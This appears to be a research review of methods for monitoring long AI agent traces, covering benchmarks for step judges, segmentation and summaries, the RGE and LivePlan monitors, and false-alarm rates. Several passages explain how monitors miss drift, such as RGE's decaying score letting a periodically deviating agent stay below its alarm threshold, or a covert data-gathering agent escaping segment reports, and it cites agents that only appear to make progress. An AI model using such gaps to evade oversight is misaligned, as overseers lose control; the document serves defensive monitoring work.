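The newest models are very good at finding facts in long texts. OpenAI's eight-needle test measures how well a model retrieves particular passages from such texts. The software developer Simon Willison reports that OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 100 per cent on this test with inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3 per cent with inputs of 512,000 to a million.

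Tracking something that changes over the course of a text is harder. *LEAPS* (2026) tested this with inputs of up to 512,000 tokens, on models including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models' state tracking became significantly worse as inputs got longer, and models that score similarly on recall benchmarks performed differently. *LEAPS* did not test Astra, and Astra's retrieval scores don't show how well it tracks a changing state.

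Task difficulty also affects performance when the length stays the same. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on synthetic tasks of 128,000 tokens. Several models did well on the easier versions, but performance fell sharply for all of them as the tasks got harder.

In the original refund case, the monitor only has to retrieve a single V. In the version with many customers whose verifications lapse at logout, it must track who is currently verified. A high score on a retrieval test is weak evidence that a model can do this tracking over 900 steps.

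The position of the evidence can matter too. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed set of answers, alongside two ordinary language models. All three made the least use of evidence near the middle of the input. On one benchmark, Jev's accuracy fell from 93.5 per cent for inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5 per cent for inputs of around 20,000, which is far less than current models can accept. A monitor is therefore more likely to make use of a verification at step 5 than one at step 450, near the middle of the run.

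### Judges that read the full trace

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models judge each of an agent's steps when they have the complete trace. Experts labelled 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs as helpful, neutral or harmful to the task. In one run, an agent accepts a user's claim without using a tool to verify it, much as the refund agent might.

Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with reasoning switched on, did best of the 20 models. It agreed with the experts on 81.6 per cent of steps, but correctly identified the first harmful step, or that there was none, in only 65.8 per cent of runs. Models often overlooked small factual errors and policy violations in long messages, and were generally biased towards labelling steps as helpful.

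On the longest quarter of runs in each dataset, step accuracy fell by 3.8 to 13.5 percentage points, depending on the model. Accuracy in finding the first error fell by 10.8 to 21.7 points. The Gemini model stayed fairly stable with reasoning but got much worse without it, which suggests reasoning may help with long runs.

These runs were short compared with the refund case, averaging about 14 steps even in the dataset with the longest runs. Length may not explain the whole loss, since long runs often come from hard tasks, and a longer run has more places where the first error could be.

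Training a model specifically for this job may help. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a small language model to read the history so far at regular intervals, report whether something has gone wrong and name the step where the error began. The agent can then return to the state before the error and try again. To create training data, the researchers inserted an error into a copy of each of 31,742 good runs and had a language model continue from there. They preferred errors in the middle of a run to early ones, so the data may not prepare the model well to catch a verification that the agent skips at step 5. Returning to an earlier state also works better for a half-finished program than for money that has already reached a customer.

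A language-model judge can do slightly worse when it sees more history. *StepShield* (2026) varied how many earlier steps the judge received, in runs of 3 to 20 steps. The early intervention rate measures how often the judge flags a violation soon after it begins, and recall is the share of violations it catches.

| Earlier steps in the input | Early intervention rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.58 |
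| 3 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| All | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Giving the judge the full history instead of five earlier steps also raised the time per check from 510 to 850 milliseconds. *StepShield* attributes the lower scores to irrelevant early steps that dilute the signal. But the differences are small, and in runs this short, five earlier steps often cover much of the history. The best window also depends on which violations the test contains. On a test set full of refund violations, a judge that sees only five earlier steps would do no better than chance.

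### Asking the right question

*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared short and full histories on runs that start normally but drift towards something the user did not ask for, although every step uses ordinary tools. The researchers built 81 of these runs and 80 benign ones from desktop, financial and clinical tasks. They tested two existing judges, R-Judge and AgentAuditor, and their own monitor, RGE, which stores explicit state.

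| Monitor | History available | F1 on drifting runs | Benign runs without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | Current step | 28.6% | 99.1% |
| R-Judge | Three steps | 32.3% | 99.6% |
| AgentAuditor | Full record | 29.5% | 99.6% |
| RGE | Earlier steps and stored state | 86.2% | 99.1% |

More history made almost no difference for the existing judges. But they were prompted to judge whether the agent's behaviour was safe, while RGE compared the run with the task. An agent that reads a few extra files may be safe and still have strayed from its task. The table therefore doesn't show that a model with the full record would fail if prompted to compare the run with the task.

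Another experiment in the paper suggests that it might succeed. On a separate set of runs, in which attackers misused ordinary system tools, He and colleagues asked three language models to score completed runs on whether the agent had stayed within its role, whether it was still pursuing the user's goal, and whether the evidence supported its actions. The models' AUROCs were between 0.97 and 0.99, compared with 0.73 for the best measure based on single steps. Each model had the whole run and a question that referred to the task, but no special memory.

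### Segments and summaries

If a monitor splits a trace between a command and its result, neither segment shows both the action and its outcome. To avoid this, the analysis program described in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) waits until a segment reaches a minimum length, then cuts at the next safe boundary. It forces a cut only if no safe boundary appears before the maximum length. The program also carries a short memory from each segment to the next before combining the results. The data company Snowflake uses overlapping segments in its detector for agent misuse, and keeps an identifier for every event so that a reviewer can find the original record.

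An overlap of ten steps guarantees that any ten consecutive steps appear together in at least one segment. This keeps short patterns from being split between segments, but V and R in the refund case are hundreds of steps apart. The final synthesis can connect them only if the report on the first segment mentions V, and nothing in that segment makes a routine identity check look important. Detecting a forbidden refund requires inferring from 18 reports that no verification took place, which is safe only if every report would have mentioned one. An operator who knows the rule can solve this by telling the model to list all verifications and refunds in each segment.

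Combining reports can also lose evidence that is spread thinly over a run. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) trained a model to divide long documents among several agents. On a test that asks for the most common words, the model's method of combining the agents' findings lost information, and its results got worse as documents grew longer and filler diluted those words. For example, if each agent reports only its ten most common words, a word that ranks eleventh in every part disappears, even if it is the most common word in the whole document.

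The agent from the previous section that secretly assembles a customer list would escape detection in the same way. A typical 50-step segment of its run contains 28 database searches instead of the usual 25, so a model would probably report nothing unusual in any of the twenty segments. If each report included the number of searches, the synthesis step could add them up and detect the plan.

With a running summary, each check takes about the same amount of computation however long the run becomes, but the monitor cannot recover a fact once a rewrite drops it. If each rewrite keeps the verification with a probability of 98 per cent, it survives 17 rewrites in only 71 per cent of runs. If the monitor treats a refund with no recorded verification as forbidden, it flags legitimate refunds, and if it treats such a refund as allowed, it misses forbidden ones. Experiments by Salle and colleagues,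 in which agents' summaries lost constraints, show that such omissions happen in practice.

Good notes don't fully replace the original text either. *EdgeBench* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 a context of either 200,000 or one million tokens on 42 long tasks, with the same access to files, notes and summaries in both cases. The longer context raised its score by 5.8 points after two hours and by 4.4 points after twelve. The experiment tested agents doing tasks, not monitors, which may need fewer details.

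### State that the designer chooses

RGE lets a language model interpret the run but uses fixed rules to store the result. Before the run, the model turns the task into a short list of requirements and notes what evidence would show that the agent has met each one. At every step, it describes the agent's action by choosing from fixed categories. A formula converts these choices into a score u for how far the step departs from the task, and updates a total:

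s(new) = 0.85 × s(old) + u.

The monitor raises an alarm if the total reaches 0.65 or a single step scores 0.75 (there are also rules for particular kinds of deviation). In one run, the agent adjusted the volume as the user had asked, then kept taking unnecessary confirmation steps. The first two scored 0.47 and 0.38. Neither was enough on its own, but the total crossed the threshold at 0.85 × 0.47 + 0.38 = 0.78. In a financial task, two unnecessary cross-checks scored 0.33 and 0.35, but the total reached only 0.64, so the monitor missed them.

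The factor of 0.85 keeps small fluctuations from building up over a long run, but it also makes earlier scores fade quickly from the total. After ten steps, only a fifth of a score remains, and after 50 steps almost nothing. An agent that took one step with a score of 0.47 every ten steps could continue forever without bringing the total above 0.59. The items on the list of requirements don't fade. If the list includes "verify the customer", that item is still open at step 900 unless the agent has done it.

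RGE uses many tokens for a monitor that keeps so little state. In runs that averaged 7.9 steps, it used about 3,900 to 5,300 tokens per step, depending on the type of task. At the same rate, a 900-step run would take 3.5 to 4.8 million tokens. An automaton for the refund rule needs no language model if the software already labels verifications and refunds.

Even when it follows the whole run, RGE can also miss a problem if the trace contains no clear sign that the task is complete. He and colleagues built 87 more runs in which the agent only appeared to make progress or continued after finishing. With GPT-4o as its language model, RGE caught 30 of the 31 desktop runs, where completion usually changes something on the screen. It caught only one of 26 in finance and one of 30 in the clinical tasks, where the agent mostly reads and reasons.

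*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes LivePlan, a monitor that updates its state without a language model. LivePlan stores a graph of the agent's actions and a string of its phases so far, such as navigation, patching and validation. A loop in the graph means the agent is repeating itself, and a gap in the string means it has skipped a phase. If the agent tries to submit a repair without validating it, LivePlan blocks the submission. This rule has the same form as the refund rule and works over any distance.

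LivePlan calls a stronger language model for advice only when a rule fires, and not every time one does. The researchers compared it with a version without rules, in which the stronger model reviewed the run every five steps. The table shows the share of problems the agents solved on SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software problems.

| Agent's model | No monitor | Adviser every five steps | LivePlan |
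|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 28.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 26.1% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.5% | 58.0% |

LivePlan cost slightly more per problem than the regular reviews with the first two models and slightly less with the third. In one run, the agent had just found the faulty code when the regular adviser wrongly concluded that it hadn't and told it to keep searching. By the next review, five steps later, the agent had decided to give up. Part of LivePlan's advantage may therefore come from better timing, or from its power to block an action, rather than from its longer memory. The experiment also measured success at programming, not how well harm was detected.

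*Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the run so far in 31 numbers, such as rates of repeated actions, loops and errors. A simple statistical model estimates the risk of failure from these numbers. An old event still affects them, but they don't show when it happened or what followed. For the refund case, the designer would have to add a count of verifications.

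The work also shows how labels affect false alarms. The early steps of a failed run may still have been sound, so Pan and colleagues labelled each one as going wrong only from the first serious error that the agent never corrected. With a risk threshold of 0.5, this reduced the share of successful runs that the monitor would have stopped from around 90 per cent to 28 per cent. Some of that reduction is automatic, because training on fewer positive labels lowers the predicted risks. A fairer measure is how many failures the monitor catches at a fixed rate of false stops. It caught about 23 per cent of failing runs when it could stop no more than 5 per cent of successful ones, and between 43 and 45 per cent when it could stop 20 per cent.

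### How many alarms are right

Long runs give a monitor many chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of windows, the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 independent windows is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or 9.5 per cent. Neighbouring windows share most of their steps, so in practice false alarms tend to cluster and affect fewer than 9.5 per cent of runs. A monitor that rereads the full trace at every step has the same problem, because each reading can produce a false alarm. Judging the trace only once, at the end of the run, avoids this problem but is too late to prevent anything that happened during the run.

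False alarms are a bigger problem because harmful runs are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 runs are harmful and the monitor catches 90 per cent of them.

| False-alarm rate per run | Harmful runs caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5% | 9 | About 950 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 9 | About 100 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 9 | About 10 | 47% |

Small tests cannot distinguish between these false-alarm rates. With GPT-4o, RGE flagged none of the 80 benign runs, but a monitor that wrongly flags 3.7 per cent of benign runs would get the same result one time in twenty. At that rate, it would raise about 370 false alarms in 10,000 benign runs. Half the runs in TrajAD's dataset are faulty, so a far larger share of alarms would be correct on it than in ordinary use, where faults are rarer.

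Reviewers examined 610 internal Snowflake sessions that the company's detector had flagged. They confirmed misuse or overreach in 21, or 3.4 per cent, and found authorised engineering or security work in 561. The other 28 remained undecided, but even if all of them were real cases, only 8 per cent of the flags would have been correct. This is a vendor's count from its own data, and Snowflake doesn't present it as the detector's accuracy in production. The company also gives no figure for the cases the detector missed.

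Most of the false alarms came from work that resembled an attack, such as security reviews and permission checks. The detector already followed whole sessions, so a longer history would probably not have cleared them. The reviewers had to find out who had authorised the work, and an agent's trace may not contain that information.

A second check can remove many false alarms. If a more careful reviewer dismissed 95 of the 100 false alarms in the example and upheld eight of the nine correct ones, about 60 per cent of the remaining alarms would be right. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) illustrates this approach with the classifiers Anthropic uses to screen model outputs. The company reduced the extra computing from 23 per cent to about 1 per cent by running a check that needs little computing on everything and a more intensive one only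 on what looks risky.

However, the more careful second check never receives the runs that the lightweight first check passes. If the first check has a short window, it cannot tell a forbidden refund from a legitimate one and will either pass both or forward both. The operator can instead send every refund to the second check, which is practical if refunds are rare.

### Work that no single trace contains

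Even the full trace is a truncated history if the work began somewhere else. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes a session, a continuous period of interaction, from an attempt at a task, which can extend over several sessions. Suppose a customer proves her identity to one agent on Monday, and another agent issues her refund on Tuesday. Tuesday's trace doesn't contain the identity check, so a monitor that reads all of it is in the same position as one with a short window. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested monitors on traces that lacked the deciding evidence, and they performed no better than chance whether the trace had 2 turns or 64.

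A log of key events organised by customer instead of by run solves the refund case. A monitor could also use it to enforce a limit of three refunds per customer when ten agents each issue one to the same customer. Each agent's trace would look normal, but the log would contain all ten refunds.

Such a log is harder to build when several companies are involved. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a bank whose agents verify new clients, retrieve credit histories and flag compliance risks. Keeping every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractically expensive, and the records are scattered among organisations that don't share them. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend recording only meaningful events, monitoring high-stakes work more closely and agreeing on a common format for traces.

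Srikumar and Nguyen also point to network security, where engineers save money by recording, for example, one data packet in 1,000. That is enough to estimate traffic, but a log that kept a random one in 1,000 of an agent's steps would almost certainly omit V. Checking the refund rule requires a record of every verification, with an identifier that links it to the customer across agents and companies. Because such records contain personal data, Srikumar and Nguyen want the common format to specify from the start who may read them and how long they are kept.
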